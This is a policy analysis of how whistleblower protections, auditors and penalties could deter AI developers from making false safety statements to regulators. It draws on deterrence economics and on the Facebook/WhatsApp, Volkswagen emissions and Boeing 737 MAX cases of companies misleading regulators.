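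But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The definition would probably exclude a server engineer who notices that a safety monitor is off, or a contractor hired to test the model.

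California's general whistleblower law closes part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a public authority. The server engineer could use it to report a false statement that broke SB 53, but it would be less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants |
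| What they can report | A serious public danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of state or federal law | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues | Public authorities, or certain managers and colleagues | The employer or a public authority; the press in limited cases |

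METR is a private organisation, so telling it something is not in itself a protected report under either California law. The three OpenAI researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or the attorney general and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

Insiders who believe a developer has misled investors can also report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, although a safety researcher who reports a developer may risk a very well-paid career.

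### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, even when officials send them follow-up questions. The tool could help with the main weakness of Article 91, which is that officials have to know what to ask. If an employee reports that a developer ran a test without its monitors, officials can ask the company precisely about that.

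The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They are protected even if their information turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. They can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had proper grounds. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public faces imminent danger.

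The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, but most of the relevant engineers work in California or London. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably struggle to get an American court to apply European employment protection. Anonymity may therefore matter more to that engineer than the directive. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small team, because a report about a particular test may narrow the source to the few people who knew about it.

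### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

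The companies must therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards. An auditor needs a standard to judge a company against, and until February that may have to be the company's own policies. An auditor could then confirm that a company follows a weak policy without making anybody safer.

The timetable is also tight. METR spent about 27 weeks of one person's time on one question at one company. The same work at all six companies would take one person more than three years, and few people have the skills to do it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline faces no automatic fine. But if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, the FTC could treat that as deception.

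The value of such an audit depends on how freely the auditor can displease the company. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of income by being strict. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them. It also created a public board to inspect auditors' work. Field experiments on pollution audits suggest that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them.

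METR avoids part of the problem by taking no fees from the companies it reviews. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to their models and free use of them. It needs their cooperation for future work, and a company that dislikes a review can offer less next time. METR also provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. Before appointing METR to evaluate an Anthropic model, the Commission would have to consider these ties, though they would not automatically disqualify it.

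Even a financially independent auditor can have little effect if the company controls what the auditor sees and publishes. A stronger arrangement would give auditors a right to the records they request, prevent the company from dismissing them over a critical finding, and require them to send the full report to the company and a public authority at the same time. The company could still remove trade secrets from the public version. Officials could then have read both versions of Anthropic's estimate in August, whereas METR had to wait until November to tell the public that the versions differed.

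## How large and how likely a penalty must be to deter a false report

A penalty deters a false report only if the company expects to lose more by lying than it gains. Economists usually analyse this choice with the model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something legal. Becker meant the model to cover white-collar offences such as tax evasion as well as robbery and murder.

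### The condition for honesty

Three quantities matter for a false safety statement. The detection probability, p, is the chance that somebody discovers the statement, proves it false and punishes the company. F is everything the company then loses, and G is what it gains from the statement. A company that lies gets G for certain and loses F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pF. If it weighs only money, it tells the truth when

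p × F ≥ G

This assumes the company keeps its gain even if caught. If a court can take the gain away, F should include that amount.

F also includes lawsuits, legal fees and lost customers. The reputational loss depends on who was at risk. LawAI pointed out that users harmed by an AI system can take their business elsewhere, while third parties have no such leverage. A false claim about a filter against hacking mainly endangers people who aren't customers, so the customers may stay.

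### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer has annual turnover of $20 billion. Its tests show that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and the delay needed to fix it would cost $500 million. The developer could avoid the delay by reporting that the model passed.

The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million. This deters the lie only if p, the chance that the company pays, is at least 500/600, or 83%. That is a high bar because the lie must be discovered, proven and punished. Even if each step had a 90% chance, p would be only 73%. The 83% threshold also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum. A fine of half that size, $300 million, would be less than the $500 million the lie earned.

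Delay weakens the fine further. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, paying a $600 million fine in five years is equivalent to paying about $373 million today, which would not deter it even if punishment were certain. An immediate fine would also fail to deter it, even with certain punishment, if the lie is worth more than 3% of turnover, or about 11 days' revenue.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even certain detection would not deter the lie unless a court counted at least 500 violations. The table shows what would deter it at other detection probabilities.

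| Detection probability | Total loss needed | Other losses needed on top of a $600 million fine | Violations needed at $1 million each, with no other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | None | 500 |
| 83% | $600 million | None | 600 |
| 50% | $1 billion | $400 million | 1,000 |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 2,500 |
| 5% | $10 billion | $9.4 billion | 10,000 |
| 1% | $50 billion | $49.4 billion | 50,000 |

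Losses outside the regulator's control can easily matter more than the fine. If the developer had repeated the claim in a share offering and owed investors $8 billion after its share price fell, a detection probability of about 6% would be enough to deter the false report.

A company can also lose customers over a lie that nobody proves in court. Suppose the chance of a fine is 20%, but the chance that a leak or news report exposes the lie is 50%. The fine then contributes $120 million to the expected loss, and exposure has to cost the company $760 million to make up the rest of the expected loss needed to deter the lie. The table's figure for 20% is $1.9 billion because it assumes that the company suffers other losses only if it is also fined. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore improve honesty even if it doesn't lead to more fines.

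All these figures treat the company as one decision-maker. But an executive whose bonus depends on the launch may approve the false report, while shareholders pay the fine years later. Personal liability, such as the prison sentences available in securities cases, affects that executive more directly.

### Becker's case for rare checks and high fines

The condition above depends only on the product of p and F. An 83% chance of losing $600 million and a 1% chance of losing $50 billion both cost the company about $500 million on average. But they cost the regulator very different amounts, because raising p requires investigators and courts, while raising F requires a change in the statute.

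Becker added up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost to society of punishing them. A fine costs society almost nothing, because the money passes from the offender to everyone else. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the government should lower the probability of conviction "arbitrarily close to zero" and raise the penalty to compensate. This is the theoretical case for regulators with few inspectors to use penalties instead of checks.

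The case for large but unlikely penalties is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin then deters them more than a certain penalty of the same average size. If they enjoy risk, a higher chance of detection deters them more than a harsher penalty. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed the likelihood of punishment matters more than its size, and early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this view. Those studies covered offences such as burglary and car theft, so they are poor evidence about large companies.

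Becker found that more harmful offences justify both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment, except in the special case where the chance of conviction should be close to zero. He also argued that better police technology reduces the need for severe punishments. If cheaper tests or monitoring tools made AI developers' claims easier to check, smaller fines could deter the same lies.

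### Why very large fines stop working

A company cannot lose more than it has. At a detection probability of 1%, deterring the hypothetical developer would take a penalty of $50 billion, or two and a half years' turnover. If it could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, the detection probability would have to be at least 5%, however large a fine the statute allowed. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies will be in this position. It also examines whether governments will think the industry too big to fail, which matters for deterrence because a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to fear a ruinous fine.

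Raising the fine can also lower p. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had the death penalty for some less serious crimes but seldom carried it out. Officials might likewise hesitate to impose a fine that could close a major AI company. If multiplying the fine by ten cut the chance of imposing it from 20% to 2%, the expected penalty would not change.

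Proportionality also limits fines. Becker's reasoning calls for a larger fine when a lie is harder to detect, but EU law requires a fine to be proportionate to the infringement as well as dissuasive. A developer could fairly object to paying 100 times what it gained because other developers had escaped detection. American courts have a similar rule for punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that these should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. That rule does not directly govern penalties set by statute, but it suggests that courts would be reluctant to accept a multiple of 100.

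Judges have good reason for this reluctance, because investigators sometimes punish the wrong company. Suppose they wrongly fine an honest developer one-tenth as often as they catch a dishonest one. The honest developer then faces an 8.3% chance of paying $600 million under one policy, or a 0.1% chance of paying $50 billion under the other. Its expected loss is about $50 million under either policy, but the $50 billion fine would destroy it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game automated decisions, assumes that the harm from a false accusation rises faster than the penalty. In its model, an organisation that ignores this harm chooses severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who takes it into account checks more often and punishes less.

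### When the regulator chooses whether to check

Becker assumed that the government sets p. But an agency with a small budget may decide case by case whether a check is worthwhile, and developers can anticipate this. Game theorists call the result the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses it in the context of designing rewards for an AI agent that audits another's work, and the same logic applies to companies.

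Suppose an audit costs a regulator $2 million, always detects a lie, and is worth $20 million to the regulator when it does. Audits are then worthwhile only if at least 10% of developers are lying. If fewer lie, the regulator stops auditing and lying becomes safe. If more lie, it audits everyone and developers lose more than they gain by lying. The share of liars therefore settles at 10%, and the regulator audits just often enough to make the expected penalty, p × F, equal to the gain from lying, G.

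If lawmakers double the penalty, the regulator can audit half as often and still keep developers at that point, but the share of liars remains 10%. To reduce it, lawmakers would have to make audits cheaper or give the regulator more reason to catch liars. If an audit cost $1 million, the share would fall to 5%.

A regulator can escape the paradox by committing to check a fixed share of reports, even when it expects to find nothing. This requires a budget that politicians do not cut after a few years of clean results.

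### Aiming the checks

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, the economist Robert Townsend (1979) studied how to get honest reports without paying to check all of them. In his model, only the firm knows how much its project earned, and an investor can learn the truth only if somebody pays for an audit. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the best fixed rule is for the firm to pay an agreed sum without an audit, and to be audited only when it reports earning too little to pay. The firm then gains nothing by falsely claiming that it can't pay, because every such claim triggers an audit. A bond works in roughly the same way.

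An AI regulator could use the same principle. A developer that reports a dangerous capability takes on expensive safeguards, so it has little reason to invent such a capability but could save money by falsely reporting low risk. The regulator should therefore spend most of its inspectors' time on reports that claim low risk for very capable models.

Townsend also found that random audits can be better than audits that are certain to happen. Random audits cost less "while the threat of verification induces honesty", and he cited tax audits and surprise bank inspections as real examples. In theory, the chance of an audit can be tiny if the punishment can be severe enough. But it cannot be zero, because a firm that knows nobody will ever check has no reason to fear the punishment.

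He also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. An audit of a company's earnings comes reasonably close to this, but a test of an AI model can miss what the model would do with better tools or more time. If audits catch only half of the false safety claims they test, the regulator has to audit twice as often or double the penalty to get the same deterrent effect.

### Rewarding confession

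A regulator can also save money by getting offenders to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of self-reporting. The regulator does not have to detect companies that come forward, and those companies pay a known penalty instead of risking a much larger one.

The penalty for confessing should be slightly lower than the penalty a developer expects if it stays silent. If a developer faces a 20% chance of losing $1 billion, it should prefer to confess and pay anything under $200 million. A penalty of $199 million for confession would hardly weaken deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to break the rules would still expect to lose almost as much as before. But if the chance of detection were 1%, the developer would confess only if the penalty for doing so were under $10 million. Self-reporting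 therefore does little to deter violations unless the threat of detection is credible.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies this idea to AI developers. It proposes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The exclusions are important because the calculation above does not support full immunity. Without them, a developer could use a false report to release a model, collect the $500 million and confess when a leak seemed likely. A deadline for disclosure would also help if officials could establish when the company found the problem.

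### Developers who believe they are safe

In Becker's model, offenders know they are committing an offense. A developer that wrongly believes its AI model is safe expects no penalty for saying so, however large F is.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modeled this problem. A developer decides whether to release an AI system to everyone or to test it first on a limited group of users. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. The economists considered charging the developer for the harm its system causes, a standard remedy for pollution.

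A charge equal to the harm deters too little if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of $1 billion in harm at 10%, while the developer puts it at 1%. The charge should make the developer act as though release cost $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. The regulator could charge ten times as much if it knew how optimistic the developer was. But then every developer would have a reason to sound pessimistic to get a lower rate.

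Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended that the regulator itself decide whether a system can be released, in two stages. It would first either allow the release or require a test with a limited number of users. If it required a test, it would use the results to decide whether the system could go on general sale. The regulator would not need to know what the developer believed. The economists cited Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test, although Anthropic restricted it voluntarily.

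The model assumes that everyone can see the information a successful test produces. In reality, the developer would usually run the test and hold the data. So although the proposal removes the need to know what developers think, it increases the regulator's need to check that the results they report are true.

### Choosing not to know

Penalties can also encourage a developer to avoid learning the truth. Suppose a thorough test costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a flaw that would require a delay costing $500 million to fix. A developer that intends to act on the result faces an expected cost of $170 million, which is $20 million for the test plus 30% of $500 million for the delay. If it skips the test, it can truthfully say that it knows of no such flaw.

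If the law punishes only knowing lies, no fine removes a developer's incentive to avoid tests that might reveal a flaw. A larger fine may even make things worse by giving the developer more reason not to test. A developer facing a small fine might run the test and lie about the result, but at least its engineers would know about the flaw.

American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An email telling engineers to cancel a test because of what it might show could meet this standard, but having too small a safety team probably would not.

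Laws that punish negligence, such as the AI Act, give developers more reason to look for flaws. But in this example the untested model has only a 30% chance of having the flaw. If the developer would be caught and fined in 20% of those cases, a $600 million fine costs it $36 million on average, far less than the $170 million it saves. The fine would have to be about $2.8 billion to cancel out that saving.

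A duty to run the test is much easier to enforce. An official can ask for the record, and a developer that skipped the test must either admit it or forge a record. With a 90% chance of detection, a fine of $189 million would be enough to deter developers from skipping the test. The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them. Developers could still choose easy tests, and officials would need expertise to recognise these.

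### Forecasts and silence

Many of the most important safety claims are predictions. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe in the next year at 1%, when the true chance is 10%. Nine times out of ten, the year will pass without such a catastrophe and the forecast will look fine. If one does happen, the developer can reply that it never said the chance was zero, so neither outcome proves that the forecast was false.

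To punish a dishonest forecast, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. The best evidence would be an internal document with a different number, but a careful company might never write one. The chance of detecting a dishonest forecast could therefore be close to zero, so a larger fine would barely raise the expected penalty.

Penalties work better on statements about past events, such as how many attempts to get past a safeguard succeeded, than on forecasts. Regulators can improve deterrence by requiring developers to publish the test results behind a forecast. Without that requirement, a higher penalty for false statements also gives developers a reason to say less, as critics of SB 53 have found.

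### Fines after a catastrophe

The threat of a fine can deter a false report before any harm occurs, even though the fine itself comes later. But if the threat fails and people die, the fine cannot undo the harm, and the company may not be able to pay for the damage.

Suppose a $500 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The safeguard is worth buying, since it prevents $1 billion of harm on average. But a developer with $30 billion in assets can lose at most $30 billion, so it expects to save only $300 million by installing it. A company that considers only money would leave the safeguard out and have a motive to tell the regulator that it was unnecessary.

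Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, because an insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want to check the developer's safeguards and could charge more if they were poor. But insurers may be unwilling to cover the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues noted that major insurers had recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies.

Becker's approach is designed for offences that society can tolerate in some number. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted", because catching every burglar would cost more than it was worth. For false reports that could conceal a catastrophic flaw, the acceptable number is close to zero. Becker wrote that if deterrence were the only aim, the government could raise the probability of conviction close to 1 and set punishments above the offender's gain.

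## Misleading regulators in other industries: WhatsApp, Volkswagen and Boeing

No regulator appears to have fined the developer of an advanced AI model for a false safety statement, so evidence about how such lies are discovered has to come from other industries. Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing each misled a regulator that depended on the company for information. The falsehoods lasted between about two and seven years, and the regulators' normal checks didn't expose any of them. Nobody knows how many similar lies went undetected, so these cases can't show how likely detection is.

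### Facebook and WhatsApp

In August 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp, a messaging service it had agreed to buy for about $19 billion. Officials wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' data on the same person, which would give it more information for selling advertisements. Facebook said it would have no reliable way to match the two sets of accounts automatically. It said this in the form notifying the deal and again in reply to a request for information, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

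The Commission could not easily check the claim, because it concerned what Facebook's engineers could do with Facebook's own systems and a first-stage merger review normally lasts only 25 working days. The Commission cleared the deal on 3 October.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new privacy terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission went back to the 2014 answers and found that the matching had already been possible then, and that Facebook staff had known this. It sent formal objections in December 2016 and imposed the fine on 18 May 2017, less than three years after the false statements. Facebook had exposed itself by announcing the feature, and the Commission might never have found out if Facebook had matched the accounts only for internal purposes.

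Under the EU's Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for "intentionally or negligently" supplying incorrect or misleading information, so it did not have to prove that Facebook had set out to deceive. It found the breach "at least negligent" because staff knew that Facebook and WhatsApp accounts could be matched, and the company knew that this mattered to the review and that it had to answer correctly. Article 101 of the AI Act also covers intentional or negligent conduct, with a ceiling of 3%, so officials could make much the same argument against an AI developer. They would still need evidence of what its staff knew. The Commission's work was easier in Facebook's case because the company admitted the infringement.

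The merger approval stood because it had not depended on the false answer. In 2014 the Commission had also considered whether the deal would harm competition even if Facebook could match the accounts, and had concluded that it would not. Facebook still had to pay because the duty to answer correctly applies whether or not the answer affects the result. The Commission can revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out. Agence Europe reported that the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted the Commission's decision not to reconsider this one. AI regulators could take the same precaution the Commission took in 2014 with little effort. If they cannot check a developer's claim about a safeguard, they can ask whether the model would be acceptable without it.

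Agence Europe reported that the fine was about half the maximum because Facebook had cooperated. It was still far larger than any earlier fine of this kind. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), the ceiling had been €50,000 until 2004, and the Commission had not used the higher ceiling before.

The €110 million fine (about $120 million) was roughly 0.6% of the agreed price. The gain from the false answer is harder to estimate. With hindsight it was close to nothing, but in 2014 Facebook could not be sure that an honest answer wouldn't endanger the deal. Suppose Facebook thought WhatsApp was worth $5 billion more to it than the price, and that an honest answer would raise the chance of a ban by three percentage points. The false answer would then have been worth $150 million on average, which is more than the fine, so it would have been profitable even if Facebook had been certain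 to get caught.

### Later EU fines

The Commission has since fined General Electric €52 million over its purchase of LM Wind, a wind turbine blade maker, and in 2021 it fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million. Both had failed to fully disclose products or capabilities still in development, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*. General Electric had told the Commission that it was not developing a more powerful offshore turbine. The Commission then learned from a third party that General Electric was already offering one to customers.

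In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, an artificial turf maker, about €172,000, its first fine for an incomplete answer in an antitrust investigation. Officials noticed that the company's reply might be incomplete when they compared it with documents they had collected in dawn raids, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation*. They told the company, but its next reply was also incomplete, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025). The AI Office has no general power to raid developers, so it would usually lack a second set of documents to compare with an answer.

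Two merger cases were still open when Chambers published its guide. One concerns the American investment firm KKR, which bought Telecom Italia's fixed-line network for €22 billion. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions in May 2024 and began investigating in July 2025 whether KKR had misled it about long-term agreements with other telecoms companies, according to *KKR faces EU probe over alleged misleading info in Telecom Italia deal* (2025). The Commission later told KKR that its preliminary view was that the information was incorrect or misleading. The other case concerns Kingspan, a building materials company. Steptoe noted that the Commission kept investigating Kingspan's answers after the company had withdrawn its merger filing, so a company cannot end such a case by abandoning the deal.

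### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States in 2008. It needed a certificate for each model year from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and approval from California's Air Resources Board. It told both agencies that the cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help to form smog. It did not tell them that the engine software could recognise an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and turned them down on the road.

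The regulators had test results as well as Volkswagen's word. Carmakers run most certification tests themselves, and the EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. Repeating them did not expose the cheating, because the official tests put a car on rollers and follow a published pattern of speeds, which Volkswagen's engineers had written the software to recognise.

Researchers exposed the software without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected American models to do better because American limits were stricter, and it paid researchers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to check.

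In 2013 the researchers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. They also drove one of them, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 km. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment was working. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them on rollers at the Air Resources Board's laboratory.

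After the results became public in spring 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix them. The Air Resources Board tested updated cars the following May and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the excess emissions. On 3 September 2015, about seven years after the first cars went on sale, Volkswagen admitted what their software did.

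In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three federal crimes, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. An earlier settlement had committed it to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. Judges sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with the regulators, to seven years.

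About 590,000 cars in America had the software. If proper pollution controls would have cost $1,000 a car, Volkswagen saved about $590 million. The fines alone were seven times that, so a 14% chance of paying them should have been enough to deter the company. But if its alternative was to sell no diesel cars in America, it gained the whole profit on the cars it sold. At $5,000 a car, that would have been nearly $3 billion, and the fines would have deterred the company only if the chance of paying them was at least 69%.

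Volkswagen's staff could not have predicted billions of dollars in fines when they started work on the software in about 2006, because the penalties in earlier cases had been far smaller. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines paid civil penalties totalling $83.4 million over similar software, although they also had to spend far more on cleaner engines. In the 1970s Volkswagen itself paid $120,000 to settle an EPA case about devices that switched off pollution controls. Carmakers now know from the Volkswagen case how large the fines can be, but AI developers have no comparable case in their own industry.

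### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. In June 2015 Boeing staff told the FAA that MCAS could switch on only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew manoeuvre that is not part of a normal passenger flight.

Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the plane's entire speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who were judging whether the plane was airworthy. But it did not tell the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2021 settlement in which Boeing accepted the government's account of the facts.

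In August 2016 this group provisionally decided that pilots who flew the previous 737 needed only "Level B" training, which takes a few hours on a computer or tablet. Boeing badly wanted that result, because airlines would have to pay much more to train pilots in full flight simulators. On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the new 737 was using a simulator when MCAS switched on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told either of them that MCAS could do this.

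The colleague was right about the past, but by Boeing's account, neither man corrected the FAA's mistake. A week later the chief technical pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft report, arguing that it worked only outside normal flying conditions, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to remove it. The final report, published that July, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The manuals for pilots at U.S. airlines also left it out.

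The FAA's training group relied on Boeing's technical pilots because their job was to tell the group about anything relevant to training. The group also had little reason to check whether MCAS operated at low speeds after Boeing had told it that the system did not.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned what MCAS could do only after the crash, nearly two years after the simulator session. According to the settlement, the second pilot then falsely told the FAA that he had not known either. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the plane three days later.

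### What Boeing paid

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed not to prosecute if the company kept certain promises for three years. Boeing paid a criminal fine of $243.6 million, which the department calculated from Boeing's own estimate of what it saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain can deter a company only if it is certain to have to pay. Federal sentencing guidelines allowed a fine twice as large, which could deter a company with a 50% chance of having to pay.

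The settlement also required $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. In January 2020 Boeing had estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Boeing therefore lost far more than it saved through the false report, but nearly all of these losses resulted from the crashes. Without the crashes, it would probably have kept the savings.

In 2014 the chief technical pilot wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". The threat of blame was probably more pressing for him than a fine the company might pay years later.

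### The prosecutions

Prosecutors charged one employee, Mark Forkner, who had been chief technical pilot at the time of the simulator session. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* announced that a grand jury had indicted him on charges of deceiving the FAA's training group. He faced six counts, but the first two, for fraud involving aircraft parts, did not go to trial, according to FlightGlobal. On 23 March 2022, a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the four remaining counts, all for wire fraud, Koenig reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

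The magazine Flying quoted a juror who saw the case as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Boeing admitted that its pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury was not persuaded that the most senior of them, Forkner, had committed fraud. Boeing's admission did not bind him, and the company had good reasons to settle whether or not prosecutors could prove what he intended. Prosecutors lost even though they had his private messages, which is more than a regulator would usually have in a case about an AI developer's statement.

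The case against the company lasted much longer. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, which brought new scrutiny of Boeing's safety. That May the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Boeing had agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

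In May 2025 the Justice Department stopped seeking a conviction and signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing. The company promised a further $1.1 billion for fines, the victims' families and safety improvements, according to Fortune (2025). Judge O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he thought he had no authority to refuse. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted him as saying that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe.

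The victims' families appealed. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had not violated the families' rights in making the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May it refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Ten years after the simulator session, no court has convicted Boeing or any of its staff of deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

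### Letting Boeing certify its own planes

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of employees does this work on the FAA's behalf, and in 2018 Congress told the agency to make full use of such arrangements. The technical pilots supplied information to the FAA but did not make its training decision, so the fraud case was not mainly about delegation. The crashes still cast doubt on the whole system of delegation. A report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, announced in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), criticised Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

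That December, Congress removed a legal requirement to "delegate fully" certain functions to companies, as the amendment notes in CounselStack's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447* record show. Boeing still employs the people who do the FAA's work, but Congress also made it illegal to put undue pressure on such employees, according to Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

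The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished plane needs before it can fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing these certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months in which both had similar findings about production quality, the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing from 20 July. An AI regulator could similarly repeat a developer's tests on some of its models and rely on the developer more only if the results keep matching.

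The FAA has been more cautious about new designs. In August it approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) reported that it had done or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and other safety-critical systems. An AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

### Why AI claims are harder to check

Cars and aircraft had agreed technical standards before Volkswagen and Boeing were accused of misleading regulators. American rules limited nitrogen oxides in grams per mile, so when researchers measured a car emitting 35 times the limit, nobody could seriously argue that it had passed. No law sets a similar limit on how often an AI model may escape its test environment or help a hacker, so a developer can dispute an outsider's result much more easily.

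When existing standards do not cover a new technology, the FAA can write "special conditions" for a single aircraft design. Elias noted that rapid changes in flight-deck automation had made the FAA rely on them more. AI regulators could likewise write criteria for individual models. But the FAA can insist on its conditions because airlines may not fly a new design without its approval, while AI developers can generally release a model without approval from anyone.

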